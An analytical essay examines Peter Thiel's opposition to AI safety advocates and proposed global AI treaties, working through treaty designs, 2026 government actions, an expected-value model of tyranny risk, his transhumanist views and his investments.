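A state makes laws on any subject it likes, collects taxes, commands its own forces and does not usually let its provinces leave. A treaty covers the subjects its members agree to, and the members enforce it. By this standard, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is not a state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 on its own authority, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack.

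The treaty has still done some good. Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons and gives international treaties part of the credit. He also treats the failure to eliminate those weapons, after decades of trying, as proof that the world has no strong global governance. Half a century of arms control has therefore not produced anything like a world government in his sense.

People who draft AI treaties mostly have this model in mind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues want to rely on the two strongest powers, and design their inspections on the assumption that each will suspect the other of hiding chips. Such an arrangement might be unfair to smaller countries, but it would involve two distrustful rivals checking each other rather than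 a single ruler.

The comparison only partly supports MIRI, because an AI treaty would probably have to reach further into ordinary life than a nuclear one. AI gets easier to train each year, while uranium does not get easier to turn into a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five years at that rate, the number would be 243 times smaller, and a fifteenth of one chip could do the work that had needed 16 chips. Eventually home computers would be able to train dangerous AI, and a government that wanted to keep the halt would have to monitor them too.

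Scher and colleagues see this problem and say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They propose stopping the progress itself by outlawing some research on AI methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and want these to be as narrow as possible.

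This is the best evidence for Thiel's view in anything MIRI has written. The draft would make part of a science illegal indefinitely, and would give officials a reason to widen the ban whenever someone found a cheaper way to train a model. Most computer science would stay legal, and Scher and colleagues explicitly protect uses such as self-driving cars. Still, if people evaded the research ban, governments would have to choose between giving up the halt and watching many more people, and supporters of the treaty should admit that some governments might choose more surveillance.

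Neither MIRI nor Bostrom speaks for effective altruists as a body. The movement has no membership roll or political programme, and its members argue about both proposals in public. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the movement's forum, rejects parts of Bostrom's case for surveillance. It points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether we must assume technology will keep developing. A few forum posts cannot show what most effective altruists think, but they do show that the movement has no agreed plan for a world authority. Thiel's description is more accurate for a handful of documents than for the thousands of people he applies it to.

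### Douthat's objections

Douthat, a conservative Catholic who takes talk of the Antichrist seriously, raised two objections when he interviewed Thiel. He first asked how a stagnant world could become frightened enough to submit to permanent rule. People would need to see some burst of technological progress before they feared technology that much. This is a good objection to Thiel in particular, because he has argued since 2011 that progress outside computing has slowed sharply, and he told Douthat that AI would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s.

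Thiel answered that the submission has already happened. He said the world had accepted "peace and safety" for fifty years, and gave two American agencies as examples. In his account, the Food and Drug Administration in effect regulates medicines everywhere because other countries defer to it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for reactors. He said nobody could design a small modular reactor and simply build it in Argentina, because people would not trust the Argentine regulator.

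American regulators have great influence abroad, but other countries can and do ignore them. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19 in December 2020, nine days before the FDA did. Russia and China have both built small reactors without an American licence. Thiel's example of Argentina is especially weak, because that country began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014 under its own regulator. The project has had long delays and stoppages, but no American agency forbade it.

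A deeper problem with this answer is that it relies on two different kinds of world authority. Thiel argues that fear is likely to produce world authority by pointing to agencies whose standards other countries copy, but these agencies aren't totalitarian. The world authority he says would be a disaster is a totalitarian state that nobody can escape, and hardly anyone is proposing one. His argument works only if the mild kind tends to grow into the totalitarian kind, and the FDA has been influential for sixty years or so without any sign of doing that.

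The examples of the two agencies do support Thiel's older complaint about stagnation. If regulators are too cautious and everyone copies them, the whole world can lose decades of cheap energy or better medicines, even without a tyrant. This is a serious objection to global AI rules, and people can accept it without accepting his claims about a one-world state. Thiel would probably persuade more people if he made only this argument.

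Douthat's other objection was that Palantir's tools would be useful to a world tyrant, and Thiel replied that he did not intend them for one. But he does not accept good intentions as a defense from others, since he argues that the legionnaires of the Antichrist can be sincere and still do harm because of what others will do with their work. If this reasoning makes Yudkowsky responsible for a government that might one day exploit his warnings, it also makes Thiel responsible for one that might exploit his software.

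### What governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether fear of AI leads governments to create a world authority by default. By the autumn, heads of leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slowdown. If Thiel is right, this should have been a good moment for someone to demand a world authority.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came closest to such a demand on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives his timetable. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which reprints the UN's own report, lists what he wanted in the framework, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. But he asked states only to "begin discussions", and said the aim was not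 "to stop innovation or spread fear". He will leave office at the end of December, so he will not see the work through.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI should learn from other industries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him naming "aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and beyond" as technologies that people trust because someone held their makers to account. Thiel gave Douthat two of those three industries as examples of what has gone wrong. The two men seem to agree about where global AI rules would lead, though only Guterres favors that outcome.

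Two weeks earlier, President Macron of France had launched a declaration known as the Paris Call. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the Barbados summit, Macron was claiming the support of 18 heads of state and government. The declaration, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks", which reads almost like a reply to Thiel.

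The signatories committed to little. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that they promised mechanisms for shutting systems down but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. Neither the United States nor China was among the first to sign.

Those two countries could impose rules on everyone else if they agreed, but so far they have agreed on very little. Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they both saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". At home, Trump has relied mostly on the companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes an agreement he had executives sign in September, focused mainly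 on self-regulation.

Even a frightening year produced only a request for talks, a voluntary declaration and a vague understanding between rivals. One year is not much evidence, and a disaster could change that. Thiel could also point to Macron's suggestion, in a video message to the Barbados summit, that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a country's market. Rules can spread that way without a world government, much as the FDA's did. But others at the summit wanted to distribute power more widely. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a country that buys access to an AI model should have a "kill switch" to cut it off in an emergency. If every small country had one, no single authority could decide for all of them.

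### How likely would tyranny have to be?

Even if an agreement to control AI carries some risk of leading to a lasting world tyranny, it might still be worth having, depending on how large that risk is and how much danger the agreement removes. An invented example illustrates this.

In a hypothetical example, AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction if states do not coordinate and a 5 per cent chance if they do. A good future is worth 1, a lasting tyranny is worth 0.2 and extinction is worth 0. For now, the example leaves out any risk of tyranny without coordination.

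Without coordination, the expected value of the future is then 0.9, because there is a 90 per cent chance of surviving and every surviving world is a good one. With coordination, the chance of surviving rises to 95 per cent, but some of the surviving worlds are tyrannies. If *p* is the chance that a surviving world is a tyranny, the expected value is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8*p*). The two options are equal when *p* is 0.05 divided by 0.76, or about 6.6 per cent. Coordination is worse only if *p* is higher than that.

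This threshold is fairly low, which gives Thiel's worry more force than his critics usually allow. Someone who accepted the other figures and thought a treaty had a one in ten chance of ending in permanent tyranny should oppose the treaty.

But assuming that tyranny can come only from coordination is very generous to Thiel, and Scher and colleagues directly deny it. They admit that a government could abuse features of their agreement, such as the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They are defending their own plan, and the figure is a guess. Guterres, who wants rules for different reasons, said something similar in Barbados when he described power moving from states to a few companies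 and people.

Thiel has also said that AI itself could concentrate power. When an audience member asked him about AI and central control, he replied that a future in which only the next language models matter would leave a small number of players, which he found "uncomfortably centralizing". He also told Peter Robinson that computers could give China's rulers "more powerful Leninist controls", including facial recognition software that tracks people everywhere.

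If *t* is the chance that a surviving world becomes a tyranny without coordination, the value of not coordinating falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8*t*), and the break-even point for *p* rises to (0.05 + 0.72*t*) ÷ 0.76. The table shows how changing *t* and the other figures affects the break-even point.

| Extinction risk without and with coordination | Value that tyranny keeps | Tyranny risk without coordination | Coordination is worse if its tyranny risk is above |
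|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | a fifth | 0% | 6.6% |
| 10%, 5% | a fifth | 5% | 11.3% |
| 10%, 5% | a fifth | 20% | 25.5% |
| 10%, 5% | nothing | 0% | 5.3% |
| 10%, 9% | a fifth | 0% | 1.4% |
| 95%, 50% | a fifth | 0% | never worse |

If the risk of tyranny is 5 per cent without an agreement, the risk with one could be as high as 11.3 per cent and the agreement would still be worth having. The added risk is what matters, and in the first three rows it can be about 6 percentage points. A treaty might even lower the total risk of tyranny if it made a private or national monopoly on superintelligence less likely.

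The severity of the tyranny makes little difference. If it is as bad as extinction, as Thiel's argument needs it to be, the break-even point drops only from 6.6 to 5.3 per cent. The risk of extinction from AI, with and without coordination, matters far more. Someone who thinks coordination would cut that risk only from 10 to 9 per cent should reject it if it carries a 2 per cent risk of tyranny. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, who might put the two figures at 95 and 50 per cent, should accept coordination even if tyranny is certain, because a 50 per cent chance of keeping a fifth of the future's value is better than a 5 per cent chance of keeping all of it.

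Thiel and Yudkowsky could therefore agree completely about tyranny and still disagree about the treaty. If AI is only about as important as the internet, it probably won't kill everyone, and a treaty would remove little danger. Thiel has said less to defend his opinion of how powerful AI will become than he has about the Book of Revelation, although his argument depends heavily on that opinion.

The example leaves out the harm from delay, which people who hold the pro-speed view would put first. A treaty that delayed medical progress for decades would cause many deaths even if it never led to tyranny, and counting those deaths would lower every figure in the last column. The example also leaves out the risk that countries would go to war to enforce the halt.

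### Whether warnings help the tyrant

Thiel's conclusion is about the people who give the warnings, so it also requires that their warnings make a world tyranny more likely than their silence would.

The best historical test of Thiel's argument began in 1945. The danger was plain to everyone after Hiroshima, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control of atomic energy. Thiel uses their film, "One World or None", to explain how an Antichrist might take power. But the scientists did not get their way. Bostrom notes that their views carried little weight because others now made nuclear policy, and within four years the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Fear of the bomb led to an arms race between two hostile blocs and later to some limited treaties. Thiel's preferred recent example, the Patriot Act of 2001, does show that frightened people give up freedom, but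 they gave it up to their own government, and after an attack that had already happened.

That difference matters because governments tend to take their most extreme measures after a disaster. Bostrom imagines that once bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He argues that a careful system with safeguards, set up in a calm period, might lower the risk of totalitarianism by making a hasty, brutal one unnecessary. This is speculative, and governments have often kept "temporary" powers they took in calm periods too. But if he is right, early warnings and limited rules make the tyranny Thiel fears less likely than waiting until everyone is terrified would.

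## Has Thiel given up transhumanism?

Thiel told Douthat in the June 2025 *New York Times* interview that he still wants technology to defeat ageing and death, and complained that transhumanists want too little. He also doubted that AI would change the world as much as the people he calls Luddites expect.

### A long hesitation

In the best-known exchange, Douthat asked about people in the AI industry who hope to create a successor species or to merge human minds with machines. Thiel had no ready answer, so Douthat said he assumed Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reproduces what followed. Thiel said "Uh", Douthat told him he was hesitating, and Thiel said there were "so many questions implicit in this". Douthat then asked more simply whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

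Thiel's critics treated the pause as significant. Heer (2025) responded in *The Nation* with an article whose summary is that Thiel and his friends "feel they no longer belong to our species". Torres compares Thiel's vision with that of twentieth-century eugenicists, whose plans concerned groups within the human species.

A pause is weak evidence, and any honest transhumanist would find the question awkward. If people became immortal and far cleverer, observers could disagree about whether the human race had survived or been replaced. Thiel's next remarks, which Torres also quotes, suggest that he paused for this reason. He compared transhumanism with changing one's sex. He said that a cross-dresser changes clothes and a surgeon can change organs, but "we want more transformation than that". He wanted people to be free to remake their hearts and minds as well as their whole bodies. He said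 "we" here, although he had told *Reason* in 2007 that he disliked the transhumanist label.

He then criticised transhumanism for changing too little. Orthodox Christianity, he said, objects that transhumanists would change only the body, when a person also needs a new soul. He liked uploading even less, and ranked it below cryonics, the freezing of the dead. A frozen body might one day live again, while an upload would be a computer program that simulates the person, and Thiel would rather have his body.

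He also told Douthat about a "freezing party" around the turn of the century, when Luke Nosek took PayPal's staff to hear a sales pitch for cryonics. Thiel tells it as a funny story with a sad moral. A few baby boomers still believed then that science would cure all their diseases, he said, and no millennial believes it now. He had told the journalist Bari Weiss in 2023 that his own arrangement to be frozen was more an ideological statement than something he expected to work.

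Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist who helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association and shares much of Thiel's religious outlook, thinks Thiel misunderstands the movement. In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Cannon (2025) suggests that Thiel may not "know enough Transhumanists". He says that many transhumanists, religious or not, hope for something close to the Christian vision of immortal bodies and exalted minds. He adds that most of those who want uploading still expect uploaded minds to have bodies of some kind and to act in the same world as everyone else.

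Cannon is right that Thiel's description is too narrow. More's extropians wanted to remake their characters as well as their bodies, and Bostrom's early account of the movement covers mood and memory along with lifespan. Most of these transhumanists didn't believe that anyone has a soul in the Christian sense, so Thiel's complaint is partly about their secularism.

### Where the money went after 2015

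A Founders Fund stake in a company is weaker evidence of Thiel's beliefs than a stake of his own, because the fund has several partners and invests other people's money along with his. Press profiles often list his futuristic investments as though he had chosen them all himself.

| Company | Business | Investor | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass Pathways and Atai | Psychedelic drugs for mental illness | Thiel | by 2020 |
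| Blackrock Neurotech | Brain implants | Thiel | 2021 |
| Neuralink | Brain implants | Founders Fund | 2021, 2023 and 2025 |
| NewLimit | Drugs to make old cells work like young ones | Founders Fund | 2023 |
| Enhanced Games | Sports contests that permit doping | Thiel | 2024 |
| Nucleus Genomics | Genetic tests, including tests of embryos | Founders Fund | by 2025 |

The largest of these deals was a $280 million investment round in Neuralink, which the fund led in August 2023. Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has said he wants implants to help people keep up with AI, but the company's first patient was a paralysed man who uses his implant to move a computer cursor. Blackrock Neurotech also works with paralysed people. Thiel joined a round there that totalled $10 million, so he invested only a tiny fraction of his fortune.

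Thiel's connection with reproductive genetics is looser. Nucleus compares the embryos of couples having IVF by disease risk and by predicted height and intelligence, though the predictions of intelligence are weak. A rival company, Orchid, reads an embryo's whole genome. Its founder, Noor Siddiqui, was a Thiel Fellow as a teenager, but that was years before she started Orchid, so the fellowship is weak evidence of Thiel's view of embryo selection.

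The Enhanced Games fit the old transhumanist programme most closely, because they treat a drug that improves a healthy body as an achievement. But their founder, Aron D'Souza, had earlier helped Thiel with his secret legal campaign against the news site Gawker, so Thiel may have been backing a friend.

The record of Thiel's support for ageing research is surprisingly thin, given that the cause once got his biggest pledge. His foundation gave to SENS again in 2016, and Founders Fund later invested in NewLimit, which tries to restore old cells by changing which of their genes are active. NewLimit is a serious scientific bet, but the billionaire most closely tied to it is Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

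Thiel cites regulation as the reason he invests less in biotech than his opinions might suggest. In The Harvard Salient's 2026 *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he says there are "a decent number of pretty good ideas out there" but that getting them past regulators is "wickedly tricky". He suspects that the Food and Drug Administration can't approve many widely useful drugs, because paying for them would bankrupt the country, so it approves expensive treatments for rare diseases instead. He gives no evidence for this. If this were true, a drug against ageing would have the worst odds of approval, since almost everybody would want it.

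His remedy is to drop the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who has the real drug. He told the student magazine that if a drug is safe, people should be free to use it. He invested in psychedelics around 2020 partly because he expected them to "hack" these trials, since a patient on a psychedelic can tell that it isn't a placebo. He said regulators saw what the companies were doing and became stricter about safety.

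This is a very pure form of the pro-speed view, and ageing is a poor place to apply it. A drug that slowed ageing might take decades to show its full effect, and people who buy such drugs tend to be richer and more careful about their health than people who don't. Without a comparison group, sellers could credit the drug with years that customers would have lived anyway. The investment is also somewhat ironic, because in the same interview Thiel blames the Woodstock generation for "retreating from outer space to inner space", and many of them used psychedelics to do so.

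### AI and the internet of the late 1990s

*Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes Thiel at length on AI. He called it "more than a nothing burger" and "less than the total transformation of our society". As a "place holder", he compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1 per cent to economic growth each year for ten or fifteen years. That would make an economy 10 to 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Investors would welcome such a gain, but it is nothing like the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

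Thiel was not sure this would be enough to end the stagnation he described in his 2011 essay. He wanted progress on several fronts, including Mars and a cure for dementia, and called it "a little bit unhealthy" that only AI was advancing. "If all we have is A.I., I will take it," he said. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that tries to explain his thinking to people he attacks, draws on it to argue for accepting more risk from new technologies "in exchange for greater growth". That argument is persuasive only if the growth is large. Someone who expects AI to be as big as the internet has less reason to fear it than Yudkowsky does, but would also lose much less by waiting.

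So the supposed Luddites, unlike Thiel, hold the old transhumanist view of AI. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do almost anything, which is why he is terrified of building one badly. Thiel told Douthat that the world has had plenty of smart people and "things have been stuck for other reasons". He suggested two. Some problems, such as mortality, may have no solution, though he called this the pessimistic view. Or society may not tolerate the "heterodox smart people" who try crazy experiments, in which case an AI that is only "conventionally smart" would not help.

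Thiel also told the Salient that universities now produce about a hundred times as many PhDs as in the 1920s. He calculates that even if science is advancing as fast as it did then, which he doubts, the average scientist must be 99 per cent less productive. If a hundredfold increase in trained people did not speed science up, a great many artificial researchers might not either.

But the calculation can also support the opposite conclusion, depending on why each scientist gets less done. Thiel himself gives two possible explanations. The first, which he calls "nature," is that people have made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones are harder, in which case science needs more intelligence. The second, "nurture," which he prefers, is that scientists became timid and bureaucratic, and then more intelligence may change very little.

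Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a mathematician needs no licence, laboratory or clinical trial. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported. In October, according to the *New York Times*, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of logic problems that much of computer science had relied on. In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Able people had been free to work on these questions for decades, but answering them turned out to require more intelligence.

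Thiel had expected some of this. In his 2024 interview with Cowen, he passed on a forecast that AI would solve every problem in the American mathematical olympiad within three to five years. He compared mathematics with chess, which people treated as a test of general brilliance until a computer beat the world champion in 1997. He could reply to the results of 2026 that almost nothing else changed when computers mastered chess, and that a proof about fluid flow does not raise wages either. Still, mathematics is much more useful than chess, and other sciences depend on it.

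Results in the rest of science fit Thiel's view better. Anthropic said in September that its agents had found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but by early October nobody knew what the system did, and a researcher told CNN that his former colleagues in Copenhagen had already made essentially the same finding. In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work and found that they tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, which is fairly close to what Thiel meant by "conventionally smart". The results of 2026 refute his doubts about intelligence in fields where the work is mostly thinking, but they do not yet settle them for medicine or energy, where someone still has to run the trial or build the reactor.

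Thiel does not seem to have raised his estimate since 2025. The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) takes its title from his words that December, which express a mood rather than a forecast. In the Salient interview he speaks readily of an "AI revolution", but when the interviewer asks what could undo the stagnation, he recommends private companies and does not suggest AI. Tuddenham notes that Thiel's position increasingly separates him from the people who build AI.

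In the same interview, Thiel makes a remark that is hard to reconcile with the lectures. He says he is very opposed to Luddites, but if he had to say something nice about them, they are a sign that people are building machines that replace workers and that "some actual progress is being made". He considers a society whose industries are "beset by Luddites" in some ways healthier than one without them. By that reasoning, the growing alarm about AI is evidence that AI is more significant than he has said.

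### Resurrection by other means

Thiel's religion has not replaced his wish to defeat death, because he thinks the two have always belonged together. He told Douthat that early modern science competed with Christianity and, because Christianity promised bodily resurrection, could succeed only by promising the same.

Thiel's claim describes the hopes of some of science's founders better than it explains why science succeeded. Francis Bacon put the prolongation of life first in a list of wonders that science might achieve. His editor printed the list with *New Atlantis*, one of the books that Thiel and Wolfe later searched for the Antichrist. The chemist Robert Boyle began a similar list with the same item, and Descartes hoped that medicine might free people from the weakness of old age. But hardly anyone accepted Newton's physics because it offered eternal life, and science has done very well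 for three centuries without delivering it.

Douthat objected that Christians expect a perfected body and soul through God's grace, and that someone who tries to achieve this alone with machines is likely to end up a villain. Thiel replied that the word "nature" never appears in the Old Testament. He sees the Jewish and Christian inspiration as overcoming nature with God's help. This view makes medical research a kind of religious duty, but it leaves open how much of the work God means people to do themselves.

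He has therefore kept the transhumanist aims that concern the body, especially longer life, and given them a Christian justification that was barely visible when he was pledging money to de Grey. He has no interest in uploading. More significantly, he has given up the singularity, which he took seriously in 2007. By 2025 he was warning Douthat of "a bad singularity", by which he meant the one-world state.

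Cannon writes that, to the best of his knowledge, Thiel is a Christian transhumanist. He accepts Thiel's idea of the Antichrist, which he reads as a warning against concentrated power that offers safety in return for obedience. But he thinks "indiscriminate acceleration" is also a mistake, because AI could help a tyrant as easily as it could help people resist one. Some people, he writes, will surrender their freedom for "spectacles of 'progress'" just as others will for peace and safety.

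## What explains the turn?

Writers give four main explanations for Thiel's turn against AI safety. Some think he kept his opinions while his old allies changed theirs, and others think his religion led him to turn. His harsher critics say he is protecting his investments, or helping his political friends and attacking people who have become his rivals. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead us to expect different things about when he turned, whom he attacked, and what he did when his beliefs conflicted with his financial interests.

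These explanations don't show whether AI safety leads to world tyranny. Whether Thiel's argument against world government is sound doesn't depend on his stake in a surveillance company or his Christian faith. His critics sometimes question his motives instead of answering his argument, as he did with Obama in Nashville.

### Whether he stayed the same

If Thiel wanted faster technology all along, we would expect him to have backed the Singularity Institute while it seemed likely to help, and to have left when it asked people to stop developing AI. The early support fits his 2007 interview with *Reason*, in which he argued for speed and against a world state.

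But the timing doesn't fit the second part, because Thiel seems to have stopped giving in 2015, more than seven years before Yudkowsky publicly demanded a halt. Thiel also hadn't always feared stagnation, since in 2007 he still thought technology was speeding up.

A looser version of this explanation is still plausible. In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, named Thiel among the people who had pledged it money. They talked about safety too, but they meant to build powerful AI themselves. Thiel had probably lost patience with an institute that ran workshops on logic, but not with careful AI development in general. Later the advocates of caution gained influence and began asking governments for help. By then Thiel expected much less from AI than they did, so he would have seen their demands as a poor excuse for extensive regulation.

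This explains what Thiel wants from governments, but not his language. Many people want the Food and Drug Administration to approve drugs faster without believing that regulation could help bring about the Antichrist.

### Girard, Schmitt and Palaver

Thiel was worrying about the apocalypse and a world state before he quarrelled with anyone about AI, as we would expect if religion led him to his view. He took his ideas on both subjects mainly from two thinkers.

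René Girard, Thiel's teacher at Stanford, held that people learn what to want by copying one another. They come to want the same things and become rivals, and the rivalry spreads until the group blames a single victim for everything. Killing or expelling this scapegoat brings peace for a while. Girard thought the Gospels had undermined scapegoating by showing that the victim was innocent. Once people understand this, they lose their old way of ending violence, and with modern weapons they might destroy themselves.

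Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, held that politics depends on telling friends from enemies. According to *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026), he most dreaded a world unified by economic and technical planning. He called whatever held back that outcome a "katechon". One of his examples was Tomáš Masaryk, the Czechoslovak president, who kept his country on the side of the Western democracies and out of the communist revolution.

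Girard's theory gives Thiel a reason to fear Armageddon, and Schmitt's gives him a reason to fear the peace that a world state might impose to prevent it. Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian and peace campaigner, has written about both men and is mostly critical of Schmitt. *Wired* traces Thiel's interest in these ideas back about thirty years. Palaver first met Thiel in the early 1990s, according to the Austrian magazine *Falter*, as quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*.

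In July 2004 Thiel and the theologian Robert Hamerton-Kelly held a conference at Stanford called "Politics and Apocalypse", where they discussed world affairs with Girard. Thiel presented an essay that was later published as *The Straussian Moment* (Thiel, 2007). The title refers to Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who thought that earlier philosophers had hidden their most dangerous opinions between the lines.

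The essay begins with the attacks of September 2001. Thiel argues that after the religious wars of the seventeenth century, European thinkers stopped asking what human beings are and what makes a good life, because people had killed each other over the answers. John Locke and his successors encouraged people to get rich instead. This worked so well that Americans forgot it was a compromise. Then a group of mostly well-off, educated Saudis attacked them for religious reasons. Poverty could hardly explain the actions of Osama bin Laden, who had inherited a fortune that Thiel put at $250 million.

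Critics disagree about what Thiel concluded in the essay. Unpopular Front's *Reading Thiel's Op-Ed* interprets him as presenting Schmitt and Strauss as two violent extremes and offering Girard as a moderate way out. Cesarale and Pasquinelli read the essay as a defence of Schmitt, and quote its line that a world state uniting humanity is "a logical impossibility" unless aliens invade. Thiel seems to be summarising Schmitt there, so Unpopular Front is probably closer to right. On either reading, Thiel was thinking hard about the apocalypse and world government well over a year before he gave the institute any money.

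This is good evidence that he did not invent the religious argument to win a quarrel about AI. But religion cannot be the whole explanation. If the ideas of Girard and Schmitt had been enough to turn him against AI safety, he would not have spent the next ten years funding it.

The essay also casts doubt on the idea that Thiel's libertarianism has never changed. In it, he worries that "a tiny number of people could inflict unprecedented levels of damage and death", the same worry that later led Bostrom to imagine a camera around everyone's neck. He seems to accept that security will require giving up some freedom, and he calls the civil rights "mania" of the American Civil Liberties Union "an unviable anachronism". He also prefers Echelon, a secret system for sharing intelligence, to United Nations debates. Twenty years later, he was citing the Patriot Act as evidence that the world was drifting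 towards a single tyranny.

### How seriously he takes the religion

Thiel has worked on the subject of the Antichrist in private, where it could do little for his reputation. In February 2025 he met Vladimír Palko, a Slovak politician whose book the retired Pope Benedict XVI had praised in a letter to him ten years earlier. Palko later spoke about Benedict's fear of the "growing power of the Antichrist", and an English translation of his remarks reached a large audience online. He told The Slovak Spectator (2025) that Thiel's interest was "not sensationalist". A passage in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), apparently from Thiel's second essay with Sam Wolfe, uses the same letter. It also quotes Benedict saying in 2018 that modern society was "formulating an anti-Christian creed".

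That August, Thiel gave four lectures at the University of Innsbruck, where Palaver had taught. Falter reported that he planned to spend four hours on each, before about twenty theologians. He had asked for the meeting and paid for it, and university officials stressed that they wanted to respond critically. The library record for *Discussing the Antichrist and Katechon in Innsbruck with Peter Thiel* (2025), an account in a Girard society's bulletin, dates the event to 19 and 20 August, less than four weeks before the first San Francisco lecture. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, said he flopped. Even so, his request for sixteen hours with sceptical theologians suggests that he wanted more than a useful slogan.

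Most of the theologians who criticise Thiel accuse him of misusing religion rather than faking it. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on AI, wrote the fullest attack during the Rome lectures. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* quotes him calling Thiel's career "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus". Benanti thinks Thiel carries competition, technology and the individual to a pathological extreme. He traces this partly to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that he thinks taught Thiel to see technology as a tool for managing the decline of democratic institutions. His reading has the advantage of covering the angry libertarian essay of 2009 as well as the lectures. It also treats Thiel's religion and politics as one set of ideas, so it matters less which came first.

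Other critics object to how freely Thiel interprets what the Bible leaves unexplained. Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, notes that Paul never says what the katechon is, so an interpreter who names it mainly reveals his own concerns. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* complains that Thiel arranges sacred ideas "as though on a chessboard", and that his katechon includes the emperor Constantine, the old Latin Mass and "stabilized wealth". Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* notes that Schmitt's own list of katechons ran from the Roman Empire to the Third Reich, which is a good reason to be wary of anyone who claims to have identified the latest one.

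Girard's theory is awkward for Thiel as well. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* quotes a 2024 talk at Stanford in which he described a village that blames its conflicts on a random old woman and accuses her of witchcraft. He said that this "doesn't really work if you're self-aware". A year later, he named Thunberg and Yudkowsky as legionnaires of the Antichrist.

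Joe Lonsdale, Thiel's co-founder at Palantir, offers the most useful defence. He has known Thiel for almost twenty-five years and says that Thiel leaves open what he literally believes. Lonsdale borrows Kant's point that people need concepts to make sense of what they see. A player learning a complicated game does better with a crude theory of how to win than with none, because he can improve it as he plays. Lonsdale argues that the Antichrist similarly gives people a rough model of a tyranny that promises total safety. This is reasonable, but people can improve such a model only if they notice when it fails. Thiel has allowed for so many kinds of Antichrist that it is hard to say what would count as a failure.

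### What he owns

If Thiel were mainly protecting his investments, his hostility should have grown as regulation came closer, and he should have spared the companies he owns. Lichtenberg makes the best case for this explanation. In his view, Thiel's portrait of the Antichrist fits would-be regulators, including people who want Palantir to explain its surveillance algorithms and OpenAI to accept outside audits. Without accusing Thiel of insincerity, he argues that the theology gives Thiel's existing politics a "cosmic mandate" and shuts down discussion, because nobody can debate the design of a carbon price with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist.

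Adrian Daub, who teaches literature at Stanford, made a broader version of this criticism in his 2020 book *What Tech Calls Thinking*. He argued that people in the technology industry borrow grand ideas, including Girard's, that make what they already do look more profound.

Thiel's main holdings in AI and defence, through his own shares or his venture firm Founders Fund, are as follows.

| Company | Business | Investor | When |
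|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Data analysis for armies, police and intelligence agencies | Thiel, as co-founder | since 2003 |
| SpaceX | Rockets and satellites, partly for the US military | Founders Fund | since 2008 |
| DeepMind | General AI | Founders Fund | about 2011 to 2014 |
| Anduril | Drones and other weapons | Founders Fund, which helped to start it | since 2017, with $1 billion more in 2025 |
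| Anthropic | General AI | Founders Fund | by February 2026 |

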